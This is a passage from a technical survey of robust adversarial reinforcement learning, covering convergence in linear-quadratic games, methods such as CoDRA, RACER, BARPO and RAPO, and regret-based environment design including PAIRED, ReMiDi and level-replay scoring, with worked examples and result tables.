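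A better starting point isn't enough. The controller u = 6.6x has a gain of 1.37, so a unit of disturbance energy adds at most 1.88 to the cost, less than the adversary's penalty of 2.0736. The adversary therefore has a finite best response, w = 2.56x. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary converge to this response, then held it fixed while they trained the agent. The fixed adversary's penalty at each step is 2.0736 × 2.56² × x² = 13.6x², which is subtracted from the agent's cost. If the agent reduces its control below about 3.55x, this penalty exceeds the agent's own cost of x² + u². The agent can then lower its total cost by keeping x large, so it keeps weakening its control until the system is unstable. An adversary that was still learning would change its disturbance to avoid the penalty, but this one can't change until its next turn.

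Pinto and colleagues' version of RARL caps the adversary's force and has no energy penalty, so neither failure carries over exactly. Letting one player adapt fully to a frozen opponent is still dangerous, though. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in systems that are hard to stabilise. In these systems, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller, so the adversary gets ahead and the agent sees little except failure. To address this, Zhai, Luo and colleagues add a stability constraint to the training.

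Zhang and colleagues propose a fix for the linear-quadratic game that changes the order of updates and restricts the starting point. The adversary finds its full best response before each small step by the agent, so its training forms an inner loop within the agent's. The agent must start with a controller whose gain is low enough to keep the adversary's reward bounded. Under these conditions, they prove that every later controller also meets the gain condition and that the controllers converge to the equilibrium. After N steps of the agent, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/N.

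The method for finding a suitable starting point takes any stable controller and adjusts it in small steps that lower its gain. This succeeded from u = 4.6x, and afterwards even the simple scheme in which the players take one step each converged quickly. In further simulations, most of the successful runs of the simpler schemes began from a controller of this kind. Some schemes still failed from such a controller when the adversary took several steps per turn but stopped before reaching its best response.

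Others have built on the double loop. Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used it to design controllers from a simulator alone, for systems where the designer knows where the model may be wrong. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on the equivalence between an agent that is averse to variable costs, in a certain mathematical sense, and one that faces a hypothetical adversary. It studies convergence for both problems in the linear-quadratic case.

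These proofs depend on a property of the linear-quadratic game, where any point at which neither player can improve by a small change is an equilibrium. Games between neural-network policies do not have this property in general. A practical check is to freeze the trained agent and train a new adversary against it. If the new adversary does much more harm than the old one, the original pair was not at an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the check is inconclusive, because training may have missed a stronger adversary.

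### Restraining the adversary

Much recent work tries to stop the adversary from overwhelming the agent. One way is to penalize the energy of its disturbances, as H-infinity control does, but this requires choosing a penalty weight. The 2025 method by Lee and Lee adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the game's estimated value J is positive and lowering it when J is negative.

In the 2026 paper, the same two researchers remove the price altogether. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), has the adversary maximise

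(total cost to the agent) / (total energy of the disturbance)

A larger force helps the adversary only if it raises the agent's cost by a greater percentage than it raises the energy. For instance, doubling a force quadruples its energy, so it helps the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. The agent's goal is unchanged, though its steps are rescaled.

The pendulum starts slightly off balance, so the agent has some cost even without a disturbance. If the adversary maximised the literal ratio, it could make it arbitrarily large by pushing more and more gently. Lee and Lee introduced an offset to prevent division by numbers close to zero, and this also avoids the problem. In effect, the adversary maximises (1 + cost)/(1 + energy).

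The results depended strongly on the task. On the single pole, CoDRA did more harm than good. It lowered the cost of the worst combination of masses from 19.40 to 16.67, but it raised the cost under the largest force from 28.76 to 34.14, and its cost without a disturbance was 1.91, three times that of ordinary training.

The harder task was a double pendulum, with one pole hinged on top of another, where a fall ends the episode and carries a penalty. CoDRA had the lowest cost on this task at every level of force. At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54–100% with the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the limit of 5 used in training, it fell in 78% with CoDRA and in 87–100% with the others. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses. In the ninth, which had the heaviest upper pole and the lightest lower one, its cost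 was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the controller trained with an adversary that replaced actions.

CoDRA also had the lowest cost without any force, at 0.08, so it seems to avoid the trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance on this task. But the cost for ordinary training was about 30 times as high under the same conditions, so it had not mastered the task. Part of CoDRA's advantage must come from simply learning to balance the poles better.

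A learned adversary may not always be necessary for that. Lee and Lee also trained a controller with random forces, and on the double pendulum it did better than the five main alternatives in most tests. At a force of 2, its cost was 2.54 and CoDRA's was 0.62. Averaged over the combinations of masses, the difference between the two could be due to chance. Lee and Lee say that CoDRA has no formal H-infinity guarantee. The gain in H-infinity control is the worst ratio over all disturbances, whereas CoDRA uses the ratio for the one adversary it learned. Its tests also used constant forces not optimised to do harm.

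Another option is for the adversary to ease off when the agent is already in difficulty. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, argue that pushing a robot that is about to fall teaches it very little. In their method, RACER, the adversary's reward is

−(the agent's reward + R)

where R is zero in safe states and grows as the robot gets closer to losing control. For a walking robot, R rises when the torso drops below a certain height, for example. The adversary thus loses reward by attacking a robot that is already falling, and looks for ways to slow it down while it is still upright.

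RACER also changes how the agent estimates its future return. The underlying algorithm trains two neural networks, called critics, to predict this return and uses the lower prediction to guard against overestimation. Under attack, the two predictions tend to differ more, so the lower one becomes too low. RACER adds a penalty for large differences between them.

Wu and colleagues trained each method five times on four MuJoCo tasks, then froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. On the two-legged running task, RACER's average return was 300 (standard deviation 47 between runs) and RARL's was 258 (standard deviation 50). On the one-legged hopper, RACER averaged 190 and RARL 153, but RACER's standard deviation was 191. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but with only five runs and such wide spreads, the evidence for any single task is weak. The comparison also shows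 little about the trade-off between robustness and performance without an attack, because it doesn't compare each agent's returns with and without one.

Adding R means the adversary's reward is no longer the exact negative of the agent's, so an equilibrium policy need not be robust, even if RACER trains better policies than RARL in practice.

### Whether robustness has to cost ordinary performance

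The drone example has an inherent tradeoff between average cost and worst-case gain. In other settings, one policy may be best by both standards, and a loss of ordinary return then means that training failed to find it.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) studies such a setting, in which the adversary shifts the agent's observations only by amounts that leave the best action unchanged. A perfect agent would take that action with or without the attack, so it would lose nothing by being robust. In practice, however, plain adversarial training, in which the adversary looks for the observations that lower the return most, cut the agent's return when it was not under attack by 32% to 72% on four MuJoCo tasks.

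One proposed explanation for why training against a strong adversary can produce mediocre policies is the shape of the problem that the learning algorithm has to solve. The algorithm improves a policy in small steps, each chosen to raise the return. A strong adversary sharply lowers the return of every policy with a weakness, so policies with low returns separate the good ones. The algorithm can then get stuck at a local optimum, with a policy that is robust but not very good. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting points led to such a policy.

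The proposed solution, BARPO, instead has the adversary look for the observation that most changes the agent's choice of action, measured by KL divergence, whether or not the change lowers the return. This is usually a milder attack. BARPO also adds some training without an adversary. In the table, the first number in each cell is the return without an attack, and the second is the lowest return under six attacks. Each number is for the median agent from a group of training runs, with 17 runs for BARPO.

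| Task | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO improved both numbers on every task compared with plain adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training, its unattacked return was 4% lower on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Ant, and no lower on the other two tasks. Most of the loss from plain adversarial training was therefore avoidable, as the theory predicts.

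In a further experiment, Li and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by adding only ordinary training to the plain adversarial method. HalfCheetah's unattacked return recovered to 4,997, but its lowest return under attack stayed at 1,086. Ordinary training was thus enough to restore normal performance, and the adversary's new aim accounts for most of the improvement under attack. Testing six attacks can't establish the true worst case. Even with BARPO, the agents lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the most damaging of the six, so they were still far from the theory's perfect agent.

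Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, make the trade adjustable. Their adversary changes the transition probabilities themselves. It may choose any distribution p for the next state whose KL divergence from the simulator's distribution p̂ is at most a budget ε. Searching through all these distributions would be hopeless, so they use an equivalent "dual" problem with a single unknown number η. If V is the value of the next state, then

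min over p of E_p[V] = max over η ≥ 0 of { −(1/η) ln E_p̂[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η }

Computing the right-hand side requires only samples from the ordinary simulator. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(−ηV) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes bad outcomes more likely. Suppose a running robot has a 0.2 chance of falling, and being upright is worth 2 more than having fallen. A budget of 0.105 lets the adversary raise the chance of falling to 0.4, with η about 0.49. A neural network learns to predict η for each situation, which saves time.

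This kind of adversary can only reweight outcomes that the simulator can already produce, so it has no effect in a simulator without randomness, where each action has only one possible outcome. Kim and Sreenath therefore run a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. They apply the same exponential weighting to the collection, so the agent trains more often in the simulators where it currently does badly, whereas domain randomization would sample them evenly.

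The budget ε limits how much ordinary return the robust policy, the one with the best worst-case return, can give up. Kim and Sreenath show that any policy's worst-case return is below its ordinary return by at most an amount proportional to √ε. This holds for the policy with the best ordinary return, and the robust policy's worst-case return is at least as high as that policy's. Since the robust policy's ordinary return is at least its worst-case return, it too falls short of the best ordinary return by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A policy found by imperfect training could lose more, as the plain adversarial agents in Li and colleagues' study did.

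The method, called RAPO, was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. During training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The hard test doubled both maximums and the range of the random forces.

| Method | Error in familiar conditions | Error in the hard test | Crashes in the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
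| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO was almost as accurate as ordinary training in familiar conditions and about twice as accurate in the hard test. The errors cover only the flights that didn't crash, which makes methods that crashed often look more accurate than they were, so RAPO's real lead is probably larger than the measured one. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 test flights, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number, so the count is unclear. If it was 20, a method with a true crash rate of 14% would have a 5% chance of producing no crashes.

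## Regret in place of return

RARL rewards its adversary for lowering the agent's return, which the adversary can do most reliably by setting an impossible task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used an adversary with this reward to build mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks, and it learned to build mazes where the agent couldn't reach the goal and so learned nothing useful.

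A designer can restrict the adversary, as RARL does by capping its force, but the cap has to be tuned. Many tasks also have no known quick test of whether a level (the usual term for a configuration in environment design) is solvable. Dennis and colleagues changed the adversary's reward instead.

### A level that no policy can solve

Unsolvable levels are a problem for the worst-case criterion itself, as well as for training. Here are the returns of two policies on three invented levels.

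| | Unsolvable level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Both policies guarantee 0, and so does any mixture of them. The maximin criterion therefore ranks them all equally, and every policy counts as robust. An adversary that always picks the unsolvable level is in equilibrium with all of them.

A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. If A and B are the only policies available, the best possible returns are 0, 10 and 7, and the regrets are as follows.

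| | Unsolvable level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No policy could have done better on the unsolvable level, so an adversary whose reward is the agent's regret gets no reward for choosing it. A minimax regret policy makes the largest regret as small as possible, and this criterion favors B over A.

An agent that can randomise does better still. If it plays A with probability x, its average regret is 2(1 − x) on level 1 and 3x on level 2. Both equal 1.2 at x = 0.4. The adversary's matching strategy is to choose level 1 with probability 0.6 and level 2 with probability 0.4, since A and B then both have an average regret of 1.2.

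### What the regret guarantee covers

Write best(P) for the highest return that any policy can get in configuration P. The adversary's payoff is

Regret(π, P) = best(P) − R(π, P)

The adversary's reward is no longer the negative of the agent's return, because it includes the term best(P). That term depends only on the configuration, so it changes which configurations the adversary prefers but not which policies the agent prefers. For any fixed mixture of configurations, the average of best(P) is constant, so the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret. The equilibria are therefore the same whether the designer rewards the agent with its return or with minus its regret.

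With the second choice the game is zero-sum, and the earlier proof of robustness applies once minus regret takes the place of return. The agent's policy π* at a Nash equilibrium is a minimax regret policy. If ρ is its largest regret, then

R(π*, P) ≥ best(P) − ρ for every P in the uncertainty set

The agent's return is thus within ρ of the best achievable for each P, so the guaranteed return is low wherever the best achievable return is low. The agent's lowest return over the whole set is at least min best(P) − ρ, where min best(P) is the minimax value.

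A maximin policy can guarantee a higher return than a minimax regret policy. In the example without the unsolvable level, B guarantees a return of 7. The minimax regret mixture guarantees only 5.8 (7 − 1.2), but it averages 8.8 on level 1, where B gets 8. A designer who needs a minimum return, and knows it is achievable on every level in the set, has reason to prefer maximin.

### Environment design as a decision under ignorance

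Dennis and colleagues start from a partially observable decision process, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. Their maze agent, for instance, sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid. An underspecified environment adds a set Θ of free parameters that affect the transition probabilities. The parameters can change at every step, so a level is a sequence of parameter values. In a maze, the parameters are the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. For a robot, they might be the forces acting on it at each step.

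Unsupervised environment design is the problem of producing a distribution Λ(π) over levels for the agent to train on next, given an underspecified environment and the agent's current policy π. The designer specifies what can vary, and the method sets how often each variation appears. Domain randomization is the special case in which Λ does not depend on π.

Decision theorists had studied a closely related problem, decision under ignorance, since the 1950s. In such a decision, the chooser knows which states of the world are possible but has no probabilities for them. Dennis and colleagues match three training methods to three classical rules for these decisions.

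| Training method | Levels it selects | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | All levels equally often | Laplace: treat every state as equally likely and maximise the average return |
| Minimax adversary | Those where π has its lowest return | Wald: maximise the lowest return |
| PAIRED (their own method) | Approximately those where π has its highest regret | Savage: minimise the largest regret |

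They also prove a more general correspondence for finite environments. Suppose a ranking of deterministic policies treats two policies as equal if they earn the same return on every level, and never places one policy above another if the first's best return is below the second's worst. Then some Λ reproduces the ranking when each policy π is scored by its average return over the levels Λ(π) chosen for it. Choosing how to generate levels therefore amounts to choosing a decision rule, so the old arguments about decision rules also apply to level generation.

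Laplace's rule depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares an option worth 8 in one state and 2 in another with an option worth 1 in the first state and 7 in the second. The averages are 5 and 4, so the rule favors the first option. Splitting the second state into two states with the same outcomes changes the averages to 4 and 5, so the rule then favors the second option. Domain randomization has the same weakness, because sampling wall positions uniformly gives different mazes from sampling floor plans uniformly. Duplicating a level, however, changes neither a policy's lowest return nor its largest regret.

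Wald's maximin rule can give up a large possible gain for a tiny improvement in the worst case. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, give the example of one act worth 0 or 100, depending on the state, and another worth 1 in both states. Maximin selects the second, and would still do so if the 1 became 0.00001 and the 100 became a million. The largest regrets are 1 for the first act and 99 for the second, so Savage's rule selects the first. Defenders of Savage's rule also argue that a $10 bonus paid in one state, whatever the chooser does, shouldn't affect the choice. Such a bonus leaves every regret unchanged but can change which act has the best worst case. An unsolvable level resembles a state that pays only the bonus, so every policy has zero regret there.

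Savage's rule also has a flaw. Suppose the agent in the example acquires a third policy, C, which earns 12 on level 1 and 0 on level 2.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy B | 8 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy C | 12 | 0 | – | 7 |

C raises the best possible return on level 1, which increases B's regret there. The choice therefore switches from B to A, although C has the largest regret. If the agent can randomise, its probability of playing A rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and it still never plays C.

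Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. His row adjunction axiom requires that adding an option not change the ranking of the existing ones. Gustafsson points out that minimax regret violates this axiom. The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, considered this dependence on irrelevant alternatives a very serious objection. He also doubted that differences in utility measure regret, since falling from 5 to 3 may not be as bad as falling from 11 to 9.

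In response to this kind of objection, Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. The other rules can't satisfy every reasonable demand either. Gustafsson proves that no rule can combine Milnor's condition with four others that look just as plausible, one of which is that splitting a state in two makes no difference. The objection still matters in practice for environment design, because an agent's regret depends on which policies the designer compares it with, and some of these may use information the agent doesn't have.

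### When success is possible

Minimax regret has a further advantage in tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose that every return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and that the gap S_min − F_max is larger than the spread of returns within either class. Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy.

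The proof compares each policy's regret with the gap. The successful policy's regret is smaller than the gap on every level, because the best possible return also comes from a success where that policy succeeds, and every policy fails where it fails. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret there at least as large as the gap. Its largest regret is therefore greater than the successful policy's, so it can't be the smallest possible.

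Maximin and Laplace's rule can both miss a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. In the examples here, returns of 75 to 100 count as successes and returns of −1 to 0 as failures. If one policy always earns 0 and another earns 100 on a solvable level and −1 on an unsolvable one, maximin selects the first because its worst return is higher, even though it never succeeds. Laplace's rule selects the policy with the highest average return. If a safe policy earns 75 on each of five levels, and five specialists each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, the rule picks a specialist, which averages 80, even though the safe policy never fails.

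The theorem may not hold for policies that randomise. An agent that picks one of the five specialists at random averages 80 on every level, so its regret is 20, compared with 25 for the safe policy. If randomising is allowed, an agent that minimises its maximum regret will therefore choose the random policy over the safe one, even though the random policy fails on one run in five.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

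Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return on each level, which the designer seldom knows. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, estimates it by training a second agent. The protagonist is the agent the designer actually wants. The antagonist is an equally equipped agent on the adversary's side. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
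2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times, separately.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

The adversary gets no reward from a level that neither agent can solve, since both score 0, or from one that both solve equally well. It is rewarded for levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, and the reward is largest for the easiest of these. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal at step M out of a maximum of T scores 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250 and the protagonist fails two mazes that the antagonist solves in 25 and 125 steps, the estimated regrets are 0.91 and 0.55, so the adversary does better with the first maze. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the adversary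 has to find a harder one, and the levels gradually become more difficult.

The regret estimate is too low if the antagonist hasn't found the best route. Using the antagonist's best attempt instead of its average partly corrects this, but when outcomes are random, a lucky attempt can make the estimate too high.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three parties are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist's policy and the adversary's level are jointly a best response to the protagonist. The antagonist and adversary then act as one player. On any level, this player gets its highest payoff by using the best policy for that level, which makes the payoff equal to the protagonist's true regret. The game therefore reduces to the two-player zero-sum game described above.

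The joint condition is essential. Suppose the adversary always builds an unsolvable maze, and neither the protagonist nor the antagonist ever moves. Neither agent can gain by learning to move, because the maze has no solution. The adversary can't gain by building a solvable maze, because the antagonist would stand still in it. All three are in a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist would fail in solvable mazes too. The adversary and antagonist could gain only by changing together, so that the adversary builds a solvable maze and the antagonist solves it.

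Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues still prove that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the estimated regret at equilibrium can't be positive. If it were positive on any other level, the adversary would switch to that level. The strength of this guarantee depends entirely on how good the antagonist is.

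The copying argument also limits when the joint condition can hold. If the protagonist can bring the difference to zero by copying, and the allies are jointly doing the best they can, then the protagonist's largest regret is zero. With a single antagonist policy, this requires one policy that is optimal on every level, and none exists in the example with A and B if the agents can't tell the two levels apart. To hold the protagonist to a regret of 1.2, the antagonist would have to play A whenever the adversary chose level 1 and B whenever it chose level 2. The proof allows this because it treats the allies as one player, but an antagonist that sees only what the protagonist sees can't do it. As with RARL, training may also fail to reach an equilibrium.

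### PAIRED in mazes and on the hopper

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. They ran each training method five times and gave each resulting agent ten attempts per maze. These are the success rates on two of the hardest tests.

| Test | Domain randomization | Minimax adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
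| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

All three methods did well on easier tests that changed only the number of randomly placed blocks, though the minimax agents did clearly worse with 50 blocks. Five training runs is a small sample, and an 18% success rate is low in absolute terms. The result is now mainly of historical interest as the first evidence that an adversary trained to maximize regret could prepare agents for unfamiliar mazes. Researchers have since developed other ways to estimate regret.

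PAIRED was the only method whose agents solved mazes with longer and longer routes as training went on. This result depended on how the adversary built the mazes. In an alternative design, where it filled in the grid one cell at a time, the average route in solved mazes was about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the design that PAIRED used. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained cell-by-cell adversary builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score 0 in these, so the adversary learns nothing about how to build better ones. It may therefore never stop building unsolvable mazes, even though rewarding regret removes the incentive to build them.

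Two variants of PAIRED had no fixed antagonist and instead measured regret against whichever agent in a group did best on the level. Both did worse than the original, although a stronger comparison might have been expected to give a better estimate of regret. They still did better than domain randomization and the minimax adversary on the difficult mazes. The researchers think the variants did worse than the original because the adversary had no permanent antagonist to coordinate with.

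The PAIRED experiments also included the MuJoCo hopper, with an adversary that applied extra torque to the joints. The adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the agent's own over 300 rounds of training and then stayed there. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the agent's return to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary was equally strong but kept the task feasible, because it got no reward for defeating both agents. When the mass and friction changed after training, the PAIRED agent kept more of its return. The comparison doesn't include a minimax adversary with a well-chosen limit on its strength, such as the one Pinto and colleagues used, so it shows that PAIRED needs less tuning but not that it trains better hopper agents than a carefully tuned minimax adversary would.

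### Regret that no training can remove

Some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. The goal is on one side, but the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. A policy made for one version of the maze earns 1 in that version. An agent that tosses a coin earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both versions. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. The lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is therefore 1.

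Suppose the levels also include ordinary mazes, in which the agent earns at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its regret there is at most 0.9 even if it never finds the goal. Any policy that turns left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes then satisfies the minimax regret criterion, however it performs in the ordinary ones. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses at random between the two T-mazes and never offers an ordinary maze. The agent can't improve further in the T-mazes, so it stops learning even if it could still improve in ordinary mazes.

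Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Regret was supposed to fix a fault in maximin, under which a single unsolvable level makes all policies rank equally. Minimax regret has a similar fault. If two levels look the same but require different actions, all policies that handle those two levels correctly rank equally. If the agent could tell every level apart, one policy could be optimal on all of them, and the problem would disappear.

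### Refining minimax regret

The proposed solution continues the game after the first equilibrium. Let π₁ be the agent's policy at that equilibrium, and Λ₁ the adversary's distribution of levels. In the second round, the adversary may no longer use any level that Λ₁ selects with positive probability. The agent must still act like π₁ after every history (sequence of observations and actions) that π₁ could produce on those levels, but it may act differently after any other history. On the remaining levels, the adversary again tries to maximize regret and the agent to minimize it. Rounds continue this way until the adversary has used every level. The result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy, or BLP policy.

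In the example, the agent learns in the first round to toss a coin in T-mazes and keeps this behaviour afterwards. Once the T-mazes are gone, the adversary has to offer ordinary mazes. These look different, so the agent can learn to solve them.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each new round leaves the agent's regret on all earlier levels unchanged, because the agent behaves there as before. Its largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise, because it can always keep its previous policy. The policy therefore remains a minimax regret policy. The paper also shows that, in every situation it can reach, a BLP policy acts optimally for some belief about the level that is updated by Bayes' rule as the agent gathers evidence.

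These results assume a finite environment and an exact equilibrium in every round. They also don't guarantee the lowest possible regret on the later levels alone. For example, if a later level begins exactly like a T-maze, the agent must choose at random there too.

Minimising the largest regret afresh after each observation would be simpler, but it can undo the original guarantee. Suppose the agent has to bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, and first gets a signal that is right 99% of the time. If it always follows the signal, it gains $98 on average in either level. The best possible gain is $100, so its regret is $2. If it instead recalculates after the signal points to A, both levels are still possible, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200 in either. Minimax regret ignores how likely the levels are, so the agent now tosses a coin. An agent that does this after every signal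 gains nothing on average, and its regret is $100. BLP avoids the problem by changing behaviour only after histories that the earlier rounds could not have produced.

### ReMiDi

The ReMiDi algorithm (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) carries out these rounds. In the version that Beukman and colleagues tested, the adversary is a store of randomly generated levels that keeps those with the highest regret, rather than a neural network that builds levels. After a fixed number of training steps, ReMiDi starts a new store. A level enters the new store only if the agent's experience there differs at some point from its experience on every level in the earlier stores, and ReMiDi updates the policy only on the parts that differ.

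This approximates the theory. Training runs for a fixed period instead of until convergence, there are only two to four rounds, and a single network represents the policy, so learning on new levels could disturb what it does on old ones. The algorithm also requires knowledge of which histories are possible on which levels. That was easy to work out in the experiments because the environments were deterministic.

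The experiments compared ReMiDi with an otherwise similar method that used a single store. Both used the exact regret where the researchers could calculate it, so errors in estimating regret can't explain the difference in their results. When half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, the single-store method trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a standard set of test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and did better. It also did better when the adversary could blindfold the agent, although the single-store agent solved many of the test mazes after training almost entirely blind.

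The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for choosing that lever and −1 for any other. In the rest the answer is hidden and the rewards are 10 and −10, so even the best guesser has an average regret of about 19.7. Regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible, so the single-store method almost never trained on those levels. ReMiDi and the single-store method both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, the rate expected from chance. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, while the single-store agent was still effectively guessing.

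The last test used simulated robots. On some training levels, the robot had to walk while the level distorted its actions. On others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. After training, the robots had to walk without distortion. The table gives their average return on this task over ten training runs.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
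| Highest regret, single store | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest return, single store | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The differences are many times larger than the variation between runs, except for the walker, where they are about three times as large. But Beukman and colleagues designed all these environments to contain a lot of unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy can do well on every level. In others, the method's estimate of regret is too rough to identify the levels where regret is unavoidable, so the agent keeps seeing a variety of levels. A more accurate estimate could therefore make training worse, unless the method also checks whether the agent can still learn from the selected levels.

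## How training environments are chosen in practice, and how well it works

Designers seldom know the best possible return on a level, so they have to estimate regret. PAIRED does this by training a second agent. Most later methods train only one agent and score each level from that agent's attempts, so how well they work depends on how closely the score tracks regret.

### Three substitutes for regret

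Two common scores use the agent's value function, a neural network that predicts how much return the agent will still collect in the episode. Many learning algorithms train one anyway. If V(oₜ) is the prediction from the observation at step t, its error after one more step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from each step onwards, with less weight on later ones, and counts the total only where the agent did better than predicted:

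PVL = average over t of max(0, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) instead compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever got on the level:

MaxMC = average over t of (R_max − V(oₜ))

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) used both as estimates of regret in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They warned that PVL is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

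The third score, learnability, needs no value function. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, adopted it from earlier work on training curricula. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is

p × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and the second is its room for improvement. Their product is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

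Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If we ignore discounting and set λ to 1 for simplicity, the errors from step t onwards add up to the return still to come minus V(oₜ). The agent solves the maze on one attempt in five and predicts a return of 0.2 at every step. On a successful attempt, the return exceeds the prediction by 0.8 at every step. On a failed attempt, it falls below the prediction, which PVL counts as 0. The average PVL is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. MaxMC is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and learnability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The table adds two more mazes.

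| Maze | Success rate | Predicted return | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes solved | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the first maze, the prediction is correct, so MaxMC equals the true regret and PVL equals learnability. In the second, the prediction is too low, and both PVL and MaxMC are well above zero although the agent has nothing left to learn. PVL even ranks this maze above the first. The third maze has the highest regret, but none of the scores would select it. The scores would be the same if the maze had no solution, since the agent's attempts don't show whether one exists.

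### Replaying random levels

Many current methods are based on Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which keeps a store of the highest-scoring levels so far. At each turn, it either draws a new level at random and scores it, or replays one from the store. Levels with higher scores come up more often, as do levels that the agent hasn't played for a while. In a common version, a level's weight is 1 divided by its rank by score. With three levels in the store, and ignoring when each was last played, the highest-scoring level makes up 55% of replays, the second 27% and the third 18%.

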